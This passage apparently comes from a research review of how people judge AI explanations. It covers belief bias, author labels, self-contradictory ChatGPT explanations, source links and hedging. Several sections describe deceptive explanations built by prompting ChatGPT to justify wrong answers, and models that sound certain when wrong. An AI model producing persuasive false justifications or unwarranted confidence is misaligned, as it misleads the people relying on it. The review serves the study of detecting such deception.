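A shift in the threshold can look like an improvement in reasoning if researchers compare raw percentages. Suppose people have a d′ of 1 for both believable and unbelievable conclusions, but accept believable ones much more readily. When the conclusion is believable, they might accept 98% of valid arguments and 84% of invalid ones, a difference of 14 points. With a stricter threshold for unbelievable conclusions, they might accept 69% and 31%, a difference of 38 points. They tell valid arguments from invalid ones equally well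 in both cases, but the first difference is smaller because they accept nearly all arguments with believable conclusions.

Dube, Rotello and Heit checked this by asking people how confident they were in each answer. The ratings let researchers work out how many valid and invalid arguments a person would accept with a stricter or looser threshold, and plot one number against the other. Comparing raw percentages works only if the points lie on a straight line. In three experiments the points formed a curve, and the researchers found no effect of believability on accuracy when their analysis allowed for the curve.

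Klauer and Kellen reanalysed the same data along with older results and disagreed. They argued that the points do lie on a straight line when people answer only "valid" or "invalid", as they do in most experiments. They concluded that belief bias is more than a change in willingness to say "valid", and that misinterpreted necessity could account for the new data too.

Trippas, Kellen and colleagues pooled 22 studies with 993 participants, using a model that allowed for differences between people, studies and types of syllogism. Overall, believability did not affect how well people told valid arguments from invalid ones. The simple version of signal detection theory, which assumes equal spread for valid and invalid arguments, fitted the data well, so researchers can use it to reanalyse older yes-or-no experiments that did not collect confidence ratings.

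The 1983 results look different. Applying the d′ formula to the percentages in the table gives these values:

| Conclusion | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believable | 0 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Unbelievable | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.6 |

These figures suggest that the students reasoned better about conclusions they doubted, but they combine people who may have had different thresholds, which can distort d′. Trippas and colleagues give an example with two people who both have a d′ of 1. The cautious one accepts 31% of valid arguments and 7% of invalid ones, and the lenient one accepts 84% and 50%. Their average acceptance rates, 57% and 28%, give a d′ of only 0.76. If the students' thresholds varied more for believable conclusions than for unbelievable ones, averaging would make them look worse at judging the believable ones. In the first two experiments, each student judged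 only one argument of each kind, which is too few to calculate a d′ for each person.

Another way round the problem is to show people two syllogisms at once and ask which one is valid, because a general readiness to say "valid" can't help them choose. The first two experiments in *Using forced choice to test belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (2014) found no sign of belief bias with this method. *Belief bias is response bias* (Stephens, Dunn and Hayes, 2019) reached the conclusion in its title using a different signal detection model.

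Doubt may still help some people with some arguments. Trippas, Handley and Verde, in *The SDT model of belief bias*, found that believability affected accuracy for complex syllogisms but not for simple ones. *The neural correlates of belief bias* also lists higher cognitive ability and unlimited time among the conditions under which believability affects accuracy. This may be because doubt can make people look for a flaw, which helps only if they have the skill and time to find one.

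The dispute matters for warnings about AI explanations. If doubt makes people check the reasoning, a warning that a claim may be false should help them find the flaws in a deceptive explanation. The same warning will make them more sceptical of all explanations, sound or flawed, if doubt only raises their threshold for accepting an argument. For the average person judging a syllogism, the evidence now favours the threshold account, which is also consistent with what Pfänder and Altay found for news that went against people's politics.

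People may accept a bad argument even when they notice the flaw. *Belief-Logic Conflict Resolution in Syllogistic Reasoning* argues, based on how long people look at each part of a syllogism, that they notice conflicts between logic and belief and need extra time to resolve them. Some of the students who accepted the believable conclusions may have sensed that something was wrong but gone with their beliefs anyway.

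### When prior knowledge helps

Prior beliefs can help readers judge whether a claim is true, though they are a poor guide to whether an argument is valid. They are also the only defence against a deceptive explanation whose logic is valid. This defence works only if the reader recalls a belief that conflicts with a premise or the conclusion, and that belief is correct.

Readers often have no relevant knowledge. In the example about vaccines and the climate, general knowledge about vaccines doesn't help someone who has never heard of lyophilization. Danry and colleagues measured knowledge by asking people how much they knew, which measures confidence as much as knowledge. Several recent experiments have used a more objective measure, asking people to answer the question before they see the AI's answer.

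In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants made a choice, saw an AI suggestion with an explanation, and could then switch. The table shows how often they switched when the AI disagreed with them and one of the two was right.

| Participants | Switched from a right answer to a wrong one | Switched from a wrong answer to a right one |
|---|---|---|
| With experience of AI | 32.3% | 47.1% |
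| Without experience of AI | 40.2% | 51.0% |

People were more willing to give up a wrong answer than a right one, so their prior knowledge gave them some protection. But about a third or more of those who started with the right answer gave it up, including 73.3% of those without AI experience who read explanations as text. Experience with AI mostly made people less likely to switch at all, reducing harmful switches by about 8 percentage points and helpful ones by about 4.

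*Confirmation bias* (2025) uses a finer measure, the change in the odds participants gave that an answer was right after they learned a language model's guess. They moved less towards the guess when it was wrong. Participants who also saw the model's arguments for both possible answers moved towards the guess by 1.07 in log-odds, compared with 1.60 for those who saw no arguments. If the logarithms are natural, someone who began at 50% would end at about 74% with the arguments and 83% without them.

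People were also more accurate with the arguments when the model's guess was wrong, although the researchers had not planned that comparison. Some of this benefit would appear even if the arguments taught people nothing, because anyone who shifts their answers less towards every guess will do better on the wrong guesses and worse on the right ones.

Explanations can also weaken people's ability to use their own judgment to reject inaccurate AI predictions. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compares people who saw only an AI's prediction with people who also saw an explanation of it. With the prediction alone, participants relied more on accurate predictions than on inaccurate ones. Persuasive explanations increased their reliance on both, and in some cases increased it more for the inaccurate predictions. Participants also took longer to decide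 when given persuasive explanations, but their average accuracy did not improve.

None of these three experiments fully tests knowledge, because a right first answer can be a lucky guess, and people tend to give up guesses easily. A better test would be to ask participants, some days before they read an explanation, about the particular fact it gets wrong. Researchers could then separate readers who lacked the knowledge from those who had it and didn't use it.

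#### Knowing better and believing it anyway

People sometimes fail to use what they know. They tend to rate a statement as truer if they have seen it before, and in *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth*, Fazio, Brashier, Payne and Marsh (2015) found that repetition made false statements seem truer even to participants who showed on a later test that they knew the correct answer. Most researchers had assumed that repetition would not have this effect on statements people knew to be false, such as "The Atlantic Ocean is the largest ocean on Earth". Fazio and colleagues called this failure to use knowledge "knowledge neglect". They think people often judge whether a statement is true by how easily it reads, without searching their memory for the facts.

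An AI explanation usually repeats the claim it supports, often in smoother words, so it could have a similar effect. But the statements in the 2015 study came without supporting arguments, and an argument might prompt some readers to think harder about what they know.

#### True claims that sound false

Readers who rely on what they know will also reject some true explanations. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, about half of the participants who began with a wrong answer kept it after the AI suggested the right one. The black-box item in Danry and colleagues' trivia shows how this can happen. Someone who knows only the name "black box" has a misleading reason to doubt that flight recorders are orange.

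Conflict with prior beliefs is a good cue on topics where most of what people believe is right. On a topic full of popular misconceptions, true explanations will conflict with readers' beliefs more often than false ones, and readers who trust their beliefs will do worse than chance. Readers usually can't tell which kind of topic they're reading about, because a misconception feels the same as knowledge.

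### What the author's name does to the argument

Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, tested whether readers' beliefs about who wrote a text affect how well they spot bad reasoning. They showed 505 people in the United States the same set of online comments. Four groups were told that all the comments were written by a human, an AI, a human with AI assistance, or an AI with human assistance, respectively. A control group was told nothing about the author. In fact, humans had written all of the comments with help from AI.

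Each participant read 32 comments on news stories, half of which contained a logical fallacy, an error of reasoning that can make a weak argument look convincing. One comment argued that fear of snakes had saved many lives in Nepal, so people there should stick to that tradition. There were eight types of fallacy, including hasty generalisation (drawing a broad conclusion from a few cases) and false dilemma (presenting two options when there are more). For each news story, some participants saw a fallacious comment and others saw a sound one. After a short introduction to fallacies, participants rated each comment's logical accuracy from 1 to 5.

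| Label | Comments without a fallacy | Comments with a fallacy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.87 | 2.40 | 1.47 |
| AI | 3.81 | 2.53 | 1.28 |
| AI with human assistance | 3.88 | 2.59 | 1.29 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.86 | 3.37 | 0.49 |
| Human | 3.77 | 3.35 | 0.42 |

The labels had no significant effect on ratings of comments without fallacies, but participants rated comments with fallacies about 0.8 to 1 point higher when they believed that the author was a human, with or without AI assistance. The interaction between label and fallacy had a partial eta squared of 0.44. This statistic measures the share of variation an effect explains after excluding variation explained by other effects, and researchers usually call values above 0.14 large. The result also held among the 415 participants who correctly recalled their label.

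The human label made people worse at separating good reasoning from bad, which differs from the response-bias account of belief bias. If the label had simply made people more generous, they should have rated the sound comments higher too, and those ratings had room to rise. People felt no less sure of themselves, with average confidence close to 3.9 out of 5 for comments with and without fallacies.

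The AI label did not make people better at spotting fallacies either, since they rated fallacious comments about the same with the AI label as with no label. A chatbot user who knows that an AI wrote an explanation may therefore be as alert to bad reasoning as someone who knows nothing about the author. In these results, the danger comes from AI text that carries a human name, or that a company describes as written by a person with some help from AI. Participants took "human with AI assistance" to mean that the ideas were human and the AI had polished them.

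#### How far to trust the label effect

The human label reduced the difference between good and bad comments by more than two thirds. An effect this large is surprising, because most people would probably assume that a person wrote an unlabelled comment under a news story, so the label should have added little information. Nahar and colleagues suggest that the human labels reassured people, who then relied on quick impressions. Participants with those two labels did finish sooner, in about 25 minutes on average compared with 28. If all of that difference came from reading the comments, they spent about six seconds less on each one.

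Participants may also have noticed the fallacies but been lenient because they thought they were marking a person's work. A rating of logical accuracy can't distinguish leniency from failure to notice, but asking people to point to the faulty step would have. Nahar and colleagues describe earlier research on author labels as mixed, which is another reason to wait for a replication. In some studies people marked down writing that involved AI, and in others they preferred advice from a machine.

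A fallacious argument can also have a true conclusion. Under one of the definitions Nahar and colleagues use, it is a fallacy to say that evolution is true because a leading biologist says so. This is a poor proof of a true conclusion, but trusting an expert is often sensible. Even expert annotators often disagreed about which comments in this collection contained fallacies. The study therefore measures whether people agree with a set of judgments about reasoning, not whether they would reject a false claim. The topics were also neutral by design, so participants had few strong opinions that could have competed with the labels.

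#### People compared with language models

Nahar and colleagues gave the same comments and labels to three language models: GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The labels had little effect on any of them. The gap between their ratings of sound and fallacious comments stayed between 0.65 and 0.80 for GPT-5.2, between 1.17 and 1.34 for Gemini, and between 0.49 and 0.78 for Claude.

The researchers describe the models as generally stricter than people, but being stricter didn't always make them better at telling good comments from bad ones. Claude rated all comments low, giving even those without fallacies an average of 2.85. People who saw no label or an AI label separated good comments from bad ones more clearly than GPT-5.2 and Claude did, and about as clearly as Gemini. People did worse than all three models only when they thought a human was the main author.

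People and models also missed different fallacies. People were most lenient towards hasty generalisations and false dilemmas, and stricter on slippery slopes (claims that one small step will lead to disaster) and appeals to what most people think. The models were most lenient towards appeals to nature and to tradition. Hasty generalisations may be hard for people to spot because they differ from good reasoning only in degree. For example, someone can conclude in the same words that a drug works after seeing two patients recover, which is weak evidence, or two thousand in a careful trial, which is strong evidence.

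## Do contradictions within an explanation give it away?

A contradiction should be easier to catch than a hasty generalisation, because both conflicting statements are in the text, whereas recognising a hasty generalisation requires some idea of how many cases would be enough. Kim and colleagues found that people rely less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicts itself, but they still accepted about seven in ten of those answers. This evidence comes from only three explanations.

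### Watching people use ChatGPT

Kim and colleagues began with a think-aloud study, in which people say what they are thinking while they work. In June 2024, 16 participants each used ChatGPT to answer three questions, one on general knowledge, one on health or law, and one in mathematics. None said they knew the answers beforehand. They could send ChatGPT as many messages as they liked and open any links it gave, but could not search the web themselves.

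ChatGPT's first reply was wrong in 13 of the 48 attempts, and in 9 of those 13 the participant submitted the same wrong answer. Participants' confidence in those 9 answers averaged 6.15 out of 7, slightly higher than the 5.97 average for the 33 right answers that matched ChatGPT's.

Some participants did notice contradictions. One saw that ChatGPT had written, in the same reply, that Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo and that each city had hosted twice. Another saw the date of Tesla's first car change from 2008 to 2006, checked the facts over three more rounds of messages, and reached the right answer. People who noticed a contradiction often asked more questions rather than rejecting the answer outright. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), a study of students' chats with ChatGPT, similarly describes students noticing wrong or contradictory replies and following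 up on them. But chat logs don't record how many contradictions the students missed.

Follow-up questions generally didn't help much. When participants repeated their tasks with sample prompts available, such as "Explain why your answer may be wrong", they gave the same answer as before in 44 of 47 attempts. Their confidence rose in 19 attempts and fell in 8. One reason they gave for feeling more confident was that ChatGPT had repeated its answer several times.

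### Three explanations that contradict themselves

The main experiment, in August 2024, had 308 participants in the United States. Kim and colleagues preregistered it, meaning they published their analysis plan before collecting data. They used children's trivia books to write 32 factual questions, each with two possible answers. They tested these on 50 people and kept the 12 that fewer than half answered correctly.

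For each question, the researchers asked ChatGPT to explain why the right answer was correct and, separately, why the wrong answer was correct, which produced the deceptive explanations. They presented the answers to participants as coming from Theta, a fictional AI system, and told them in the introduction that its responses might be inaccurate or inconsistent.

In a 2 × 2 × 2 design, Theta's answer was right or wrong, came with or without an explanation, and came with or without three links to sources. Each participant answered eight questions, one for each combination, and received no feedback on their answers.

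The researchers compared every pair of statements within each response. They found contradictions, which they had not planted, in 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers and in none of the 12 for right answers.

One of the three questions was whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Theta wrongly answered yes. The explanation put Brazil's population at over 213 million and South America's at around 430 million, and called the first figure "a significant majority" of the second. But 213 million is only about half of 430 million, so anyone who accepts the two figures has to reject the answer. A reader doesn't need to know anything about Brazil to see this, but does need to do some rough arithmetic.

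The other two contradictions need no arithmetic:

- **Skin and lungs.** Theta answered that skin has a higher percentage of water than lungs, then gave 64% for skin and 83% for lungs. The explanation added that the lung figure was "relative to their tissue composition", which might persuade some readers to disregard it.
- **Egg-laying mammals.** Theta answered that all mammals except the platypus give birth to live young, then named echidnas as another animal that lays eggs.

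A contradiction shows that at least one statement is false, but not which one. In all three explanations the details were good enough to correct the verdict, so readers did well to trust the details. But Barez and colleagues describe a triangle problem where the model got a number in its working wrong and the final answer right, so a reader would have done better to trust the answer.

### How often people accepted them

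The table covers only Theta's wrong answers. The figures for answers without an explanation are averages of the results with and without links.

| Theta's wrong answer came with | Responses | Accepted it | Rejected it | Rating of the justification (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 616 | 73.2% | 26.8% | 3.4 |
| A consistent explanation | 461 | 83.3% | 16.7% | 5.6 |
| A contradictory explanation | 155 | 69.7% | 30.3% | 5.1 |

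People were 13.6 percentage points less likely to accept a wrong answer if its explanation contradicted itself (p = 0.002). But they still accepted the answer in 108 of 155 such cases. If the contradictory and consistent explanations were otherwise equally persuasive, the contradictions prevented only about one in six acceptances.

Kim and colleagues also describe overreliance as lower with a contradictory explanation than with none. That difference is only 3.5 points, and with 155 responses it could easily be due to chance. A contradiction seems to have cancelled the persuasion that an explanation adds, so overreliance was about the same as with no explanation.

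Kim and colleagues did not ask participants whether they had noticed the contradictions. The ratings suggest that most had not, since participants still gave the contradictory explanations 5.1 out of 7 for offering a good justification. When asked why they had disagreed with Theta, 19 people mentioned contradictions, and one of them worked out that Brazil's share was closer to 50%. With random assignment, about 140 of the 308 participants would have seen at least one contradictory explanation, and some of those who didn't mention contradictions may still have noticed them.

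These contradictions should also have been fairly easy to find, because the responses were under 180 words and needed no specialist knowledge. The researchers expected most people to be able to spot them. They warn that a contradiction may have little or no effect in a long or technical explanation.

### Why the result is uncertain

The comparison of contradictory and consistent explanations has the same weakness as Danry and colleagues' comparison of valid and invalid ones. Each question had only one explanation for its wrong answer, so the contradictory and consistent explanations belong to different questions. If people found the wrong answers to the Brazil, skin and mammal questions less plausible than the other nine wrong answers, they would have rejected them more often even without the contradictions. Kim and colleagues could check this, because some participants saw the same three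 wrong answers without explanations.

A new experiment could avoid the problem by changing only one number. If the Brazil explanation gave South America a population of 300 million, Brazil's share would be 71% and the contradiction would disappear.

Some of the "consistent" explanations had other flaws. In one, ChatGPT argued that more people had been to the Moon's surface than to the bottom of the Mariana Trench, because 12 astronauts had walked on the Moon and "fewer than 20 people" had reached the bottom. Fewer than 20 could still be 15, so the figures neither support nor contradict the conclusion. In another, ChatGPT argued that cockroaches went into space before moon jellyfish, because cockroaches flew in 1961 and jellyfish in the early 1990s. That reasoning is valid, so if the researchers are right that the jellyfish went first, one of the dates must be wrong, but a reader can't tell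 from the text which one.

None of the right answers had a contradictory explanation, so the experiment can't show whether contradictions would also lead readers to reject true claims. It may be partly luck that none did. ChatGPT defended one right answer, that our eyes have more than a million moving parts, by conceding that each component "may not be a moving part per se" and then counting the components as moving parts anyway. The researchers didn't code this as a contradiction, but it comes close.

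In this set, every explanation that contradicted itself supported a wrong answer, but only a quarter of the explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction. Participants rejected 20% of the explanations for wrong answers. If they had rejected every contradictory one and treated the rest as they did, they would have rejected 37.5% and still accepted more than 60%.

The choice of questions may also have weakened the effect. When Theta gave neither an explanation nor links, people accepted 78.2% of its wrong answers and 67.2% of its right ones, so the wrong answers must have seemed more plausible. Because of belief bias, contradictions might lead more readers to reject a false claim that already sounds doubtful, but those readers need the warning less.

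### Links to sources

The researchers assigned links at random, so the evidence about sources is stronger than the evidence about contradictions. The table gives the results for all four formats.

| Format | Accepted right answers | Rejected wrong answers | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% |
| Answer and links | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% |
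| Answer, explanation and links | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Links alone made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, but participants with links still rejected fewer than a third of the wrong answers. People were close to guessing in every format, with d′, calculated from the acceptance rates, ranging from −0.33 for the answer alone to 0.15 for the answer with links.

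Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a link, and 45 clicked in all four tasks that had them. When Theta's answer was wrong, participants were right 37.0% of the time if they clicked, 24.2% if they saw links but didn't click, and 19.5% if Theta gave no links.

People chose whether to click, so comparing those who clicked with those who didn't doesn't measure the effect of clicking. Those who clicked may have been more careful readers, or may have already doubted the answer. They also gave the responses lower ratings for justification, and the researchers can't tell whether they formed that opinion before or after clicking.

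Even people who clicked the links accepted 63% of the wrong answers. The researchers had got the links by asking Perplexity, an AI search engine, to justify the same wrong answers. The pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate, but readers might have had to search through them for the fact that mattered. Kim and colleagues point out that fake or broken links might make an answer look trustworthy to the many people who never open them.

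In the think-aloud study, where a researcher was watching, people checked sources in 64% of the cases where they had them, compared with 26% in the experiment. They answered correctly 11 times after ChatGPT had given a wrong answer, and in 7 of those cases they checked sources.

### Contradictions that readers mention

Kim and colleagues measured how contradictions changed people's answers. Si, Goyal and colleagues recorded people's reasons for rejecting wrong explanations in an earlier, smaller experiment, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023). Each of the 80 participants, split into five groups of 16, judged 20 claims that other people had written to be hard to check. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, used Wikipedia passages to explain whether each claim was true, and its verdict was right for 78% of them.

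When the verdict was wrong, people who saw the explanation judged only 35% of the claims correctly. Their most common reason for a correct judgment, in 40.7% of cases, was that the explanation contradicted itself. One claim was that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT called the claim false, then reported that he had died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. One participant commented that the explanation "sounds like it's actually agreeing with the claim".

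The 40.7% figure represents only about ten cases in which contradictions helped. Of the group's 320 judgments, ChatGPT was wrong in roughly 70, and participants were right in about 25 of those. The figure also leaves out contradictions that people missed. It shows that when people reject a wrong explanation, a contradiction is often the reason, which is compatible with Kim and colleagues' finding that most contradictory explanations succeed.

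### Two explanations that contradict each other

Si and colleagues also created contradictions on purpose. They showed one group "contrastive explanations", which put ChatGPT's arguments that a claim was true and that it was false side by side. The table shows how many claims each group judged correctly, split by whether ChatGPT's single explanation had reached the right verdict.

| Shown with the claim | Single explanation was right | Single explanation was wrong |
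|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Single explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Contrastive explanations | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and single explanation | 87% | 43% |

Contrastive explanations raised accuracy by 21 points when the single explanation was wrong and lowered accuracy by 14 points when the single explanation was right. At these rates, they would be better overall only if more than 40% of single explanations were wrong, but ChatGPT was wrong about 22% of the time. They also did not do significantly better than the Wikipedia passages, although the groups were too small to detect a modest difference.

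Contrastive explanations always disagree, whether the claim is true or false, so the disagreement can't help readers decide. Readers have to judge which side is better argued, and they gave that as their reason in 41.8% of cases. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins. He was again third in one explanation and fifth in the other. They sounded equally sure, and some readers chose the wrong one.

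In another 26.9% of cases, readers noticed that the two explanations reached the same conclusion. ChatGPT had failed to argue for the side it was given, or had argued so badly that its evidence supported the other side. For example, when it was asked to refute the claim that Neptune has more than 13 moons, it wrote that the planet's 14 known moons contradicted the claim. Readers had this cue because GPT-3.5 was poor at defending some falsehoods, and a better model might make such mistakes less often.

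### Several answers to the same question

A chatbot can also give different answers when someone asks the same question twice. In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) tested how people respond to this. They asked 252 people which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science, then showed them one, two or three passages from an AI assistant. Some passages gave the right answer, the United Kingdom, and others gave Germany. Participants then answered three questions about what they had read, starting with the Nobel question again.

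People whose first answer differed from the AI's nearly always abandoned their own answer when the AI was consistent. The table shows how many switched to the AI's answer, or to the majority answer if three passages disagreed with each other.

| Passages | Switched from wrong to right | Switched from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All gave the same answer | 36 of 38 (95%) | 18 of 19 (95%) |
| Two against one | 27 of 38 (71%) | 11 of 16 (69%) |

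Disagreement reduced people's willingness to follow the AI by almost the same amount whether the majority was right or wrong. Lee and colleagues interpret this as a sign of more critical reading, but it is equally consistent with blanket scepticism. Two of the groups had 16 and 19 people, so the results can't rule out a moderate difference.

Some participants reported reading more carefully once they saw the conflict. They then chose the passage that seemed more logical or fluent, or the one that matched what they already thought. Others counted how many passages supported each answer, such as a participant who felt confident because Germany "came out twice out of the three passages". The extra passages in this experiment were paraphrases, so a second passage supporting Germany added no evidence.

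Lee and colleagues also report that conflict between passages improved people's scores on the three questions, after adjusting for how many of the passages were right. The effect was small (0.11 standard deviations) but significant for people who saw two passages, and not significant for those who saw three. Every conflicting pair contained exactly one right passage and one wrong one, so in the two-passage result the effect of conflict is hard to separate from the effect of seeing the right answer once. Before the adjustment, average scores were similar with and without conflict. All the results come from a single question about Nobel prizes.

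### Pointing out contradictions

Software might find contradictions that readers overlook. Kim and colleagues suggest detecting contradictions automatically and highlighting them. Where contradictions are hard to detect, they suggest highlighting other signals, such as expressions of uncertainty. The most closely related experiments have tested other kinds of help.

Do, Ostrand and colleagues (2025), in *Highlight All the Phrases*, coloured each phrase of an AI response by a score for how factual it was. In two experiments with 208 participants, people found the coloured responses easier to check than plain ones, and also trusted them more. That extra trust is a problem when the response is wrong. A tool that marked contradictions could create the same problem, because readers might assume an unmarked explanation had passed a test. In Kim and colleagues' materials, a tool that caught every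 contradiction would still have left 9 of the 12 false explanations unmarked.

*LLM-box vs Thinking-box* (2026) describes a tool that prompts people to check a response line by line, without judging any sentence itself. In a study, 16 participants filtered out distorted claims better with the tool, but needed more time and effort. Checking every line keeps people from trusting an explanation just because nothing in it was flagged. It might also have exposed the gap in the Mariana Trench argument, which a contradiction detector would have missed.

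Other software compares answers rather than sentences. *RELIC* (2023) presents an interface that generates several responses from the same model and shows where their claims differ. In an evaluation with ten participants, the interface helped people verify the text. If the model made the same mistake every time, though, its responses would agree and the interface would not reveal the mistake.

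## Does hedged wording help readers reject a false explanation?

A model that makes the same mistake every time may still express doubt. Readers can notice a hedge such as "I'm not sure, but" without knowing anything about the subject, and experiments show that hedges make people more cautious. But like any cue, a hedge is useful only if it appears more often with wrong answers than with right ones, and an author who sets out to mislead can choose whatever wording works best.

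### What the model's wording conveys

A model's internal confidence is the probability it assigns to its answer. This can differ from how sure the answer sounds and from how likely a reader thinks it is to be right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) gives a made-up example in which the model assigns its answer a probability of 46%, but a reader of its explanation thinks the answer is 95% likely to be right.

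To measure this gap, they took the probabilities that GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 assigned to the options in multiple-choice questions. For trivia questions, they asked GPT-4o mini whether its own answer was true and recorded the probability it gave to "true". Participants saw each question with the model's answer and explanation, but not the probabilities, and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

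The table shows how well each set of estimates separated right answers from wrong ones. The measure, AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Model | Model's own probabilities | Readers of its explanations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.59 |

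If confidence is normally distributed with equal variance for right and wrong answers, these figures correspond to a d′ of about 1 for the models and between 0.3 and 0.4 for the readers. The models' probabilities contained a good deal of information about which answers were wrong, but little of it reached the readers.

In a second experiment, 179 people read explanations that began with phrases such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". They thought an answer was more likely to be right when the phrase was more confident. They also thought so when the explanation was longer, although length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for answers with a statement of confidence and no reasons.

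The hedges in this experiment sometimes changed the argument as well as the tone. When Steyvers and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to sound unsure about a correct physics answer, it made up a reason for doubt, suggesting that two carts that stick together may not be moving in the same direction. Readers of such explanations may have reacted to the weaker argument rather than the hedge. The answers without reasons avoid this problem.

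The researchers then estimated what would happen if a model's wording matched its internal confidence. They kept only the ratings where the two already agreed, such as when an unsure explanation accompanied a low probability. In this subset, readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But this was a simulation, and nobody used a system that hedged this way throughout.

Matched wording did not help participants choose the right option. They could see that an answer was doubtful but didn't know which option to choose instead. Across all the multiple-choice experiments, people who overrode the model were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. This limitation matters less for true-or-false claims, because a reader who rejects a wrong verdict is left with the right one.

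### Hedges placed at random

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered experiment on how people act on hedges. The 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions that most people would not know the answers to, and could search the internet. One group had no AI help. The others saw responses attributed to a fictional "AI system A". The researchers adapted these responses from answers Microsoft's Copilot gave in July 2023. Four of the eight responses gave the wrong answer.

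Two of the groups saw hedges on a random half of the responses. One group's hedges were in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me"), and the other's were impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). The text was otherwise the same.

| Group | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
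| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

Only the first-person group differed significantly from the group that saw no hedges. The two hedged groups did not differ significantly from each other in agreement or accuracy, although Kim and colleagues conclude that first-person wording works better. On individual answers, the impersonal hedge seemed to have the larger effect, lowering agreement from 84.7% to 70.9%. The first-person hedge lowered it from 79.5% to 73.4%, a drop that was not statistically significant.

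First-person hedges may instead have made people warier of the whole system. People who saw them were less willing to use the system again and more often blamed the hedges on the AI's own limitations (20.7%, against 7.4% in the impersonal group).

The researchers placed hedges without regard to whether the answer was right, so a hedge gave readers no information about correctness, even though the accuracy figures seem to favor hedging. The next table shows the researchers' exploratory estimates separately for right and wrong answers, along with d′ calculated from those estimates.

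| Answer shown | Accepted when right | Rejected when wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-person group, no hedge | 92.2% | 43.6% | 1.26 |
| First-person group, hedge | 89.2% | 52.0% | 1.29 |
| Impersonal group, no hedge | 94.8% | 32.8% | 1.18 |
| Impersonal group, hedge | 83.1% | 48.0% | 0.91 |

Within each group, hedges made people more sceptical of all answers, but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. They raised accuracy because people were accepting too many answers from a system that was wrong half the time. With an accurate enough system, the same hedges would lower accuracy. The first-person hedge lowered accuracy by 3 points on right answers and raised it by 8.4 on wrong ones, so adding it at random would raise overall accuracy only if more than about a quarter of the answers were wrong. For the impersonal hedge, the threshold is about 43%.

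The estimates are rough because they come from only four right and four wrong answers. An occasional hedge may also have led people to check answers that carried no hedge, a benefit that d′ for individual hedges doesn't measure. People in the first-person group rejected 43.6% of wrong answers that carried no hedge, compared with 33.0% in the group that never saw a hedge.

People given a false explanation hedged in the first person still did worse than people without AI help. They accepted 48% of the wrong answers, while those without help gave the wrong answer to only 35.3% of the same questions.

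Hedges also barely reduce people's confidence in their decisions. In both hedged groups, participants' confidence in their final answers was less than 0.2 points lower on a five-point scale when the AI hedged. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a similarly small difference, about a quarter of a point out of seven, between decisions made with a more certain and a less certain AI. General warnings seem to affect confidence even less. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), warnings about the risks of using language models for health information lowered people's stated trust in the models, but not their confidence in their decisions about whether to rely on them.

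### Why an answer without a hedge sounds certain

Hedged wording can help readers spot errors only if models use it. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) gave 284 multiple-choice questions to nine models from 2023, including GPT-4, Claude-2 and LLaMA-2. With an ordinary prompt, only 5% of the answers contained any expression of certainty or doubt.

The models expressed certainty or uncertainty more often when the prompt asked them to state how certain they were or to explain their thinking, but they tended to sound sure. With those prompts, 20% of answers expressed certainty and 14% contained a hedge. Hedged answers were wrong more often than answers that expressed certainty (68% versus 47%), so a hedge was some evidence that the answer was wrong. Combined with other figures in the paper, these percentages imply that the models hedged on roughly 17% of their wrong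 answers and 10% of their right ones. A reader who rejected hedged answers and accepted everything else would distinguish right answers from wrong ones with a d′ of only about 0.3.

Most answers contain neither hedges nor expressions of certainty, so it matters how people interpret plain statements. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people questions about obscure capital cities, along with only the opening words of an imaginary AI agent's answer. People relied on the agent about 90% of the time when the opening was confident ("I'm certain it's") and looked up the answer about 90% of the time when it was hedged. They relied on plain openings such as "The answer is" about as often as on confident ones, so people treat a model that never expresses doubt as if it had said it was certain.

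Readers could correct for this if they knew that a particular system hedged whenever it was unsure, because a plain answer would then mean it was sure. They don't seem to reason this way even about refusals, which are a stronger signal than hedges. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), people did not appear to see a system's definite answers as more confident when it had refused to answer other questions.

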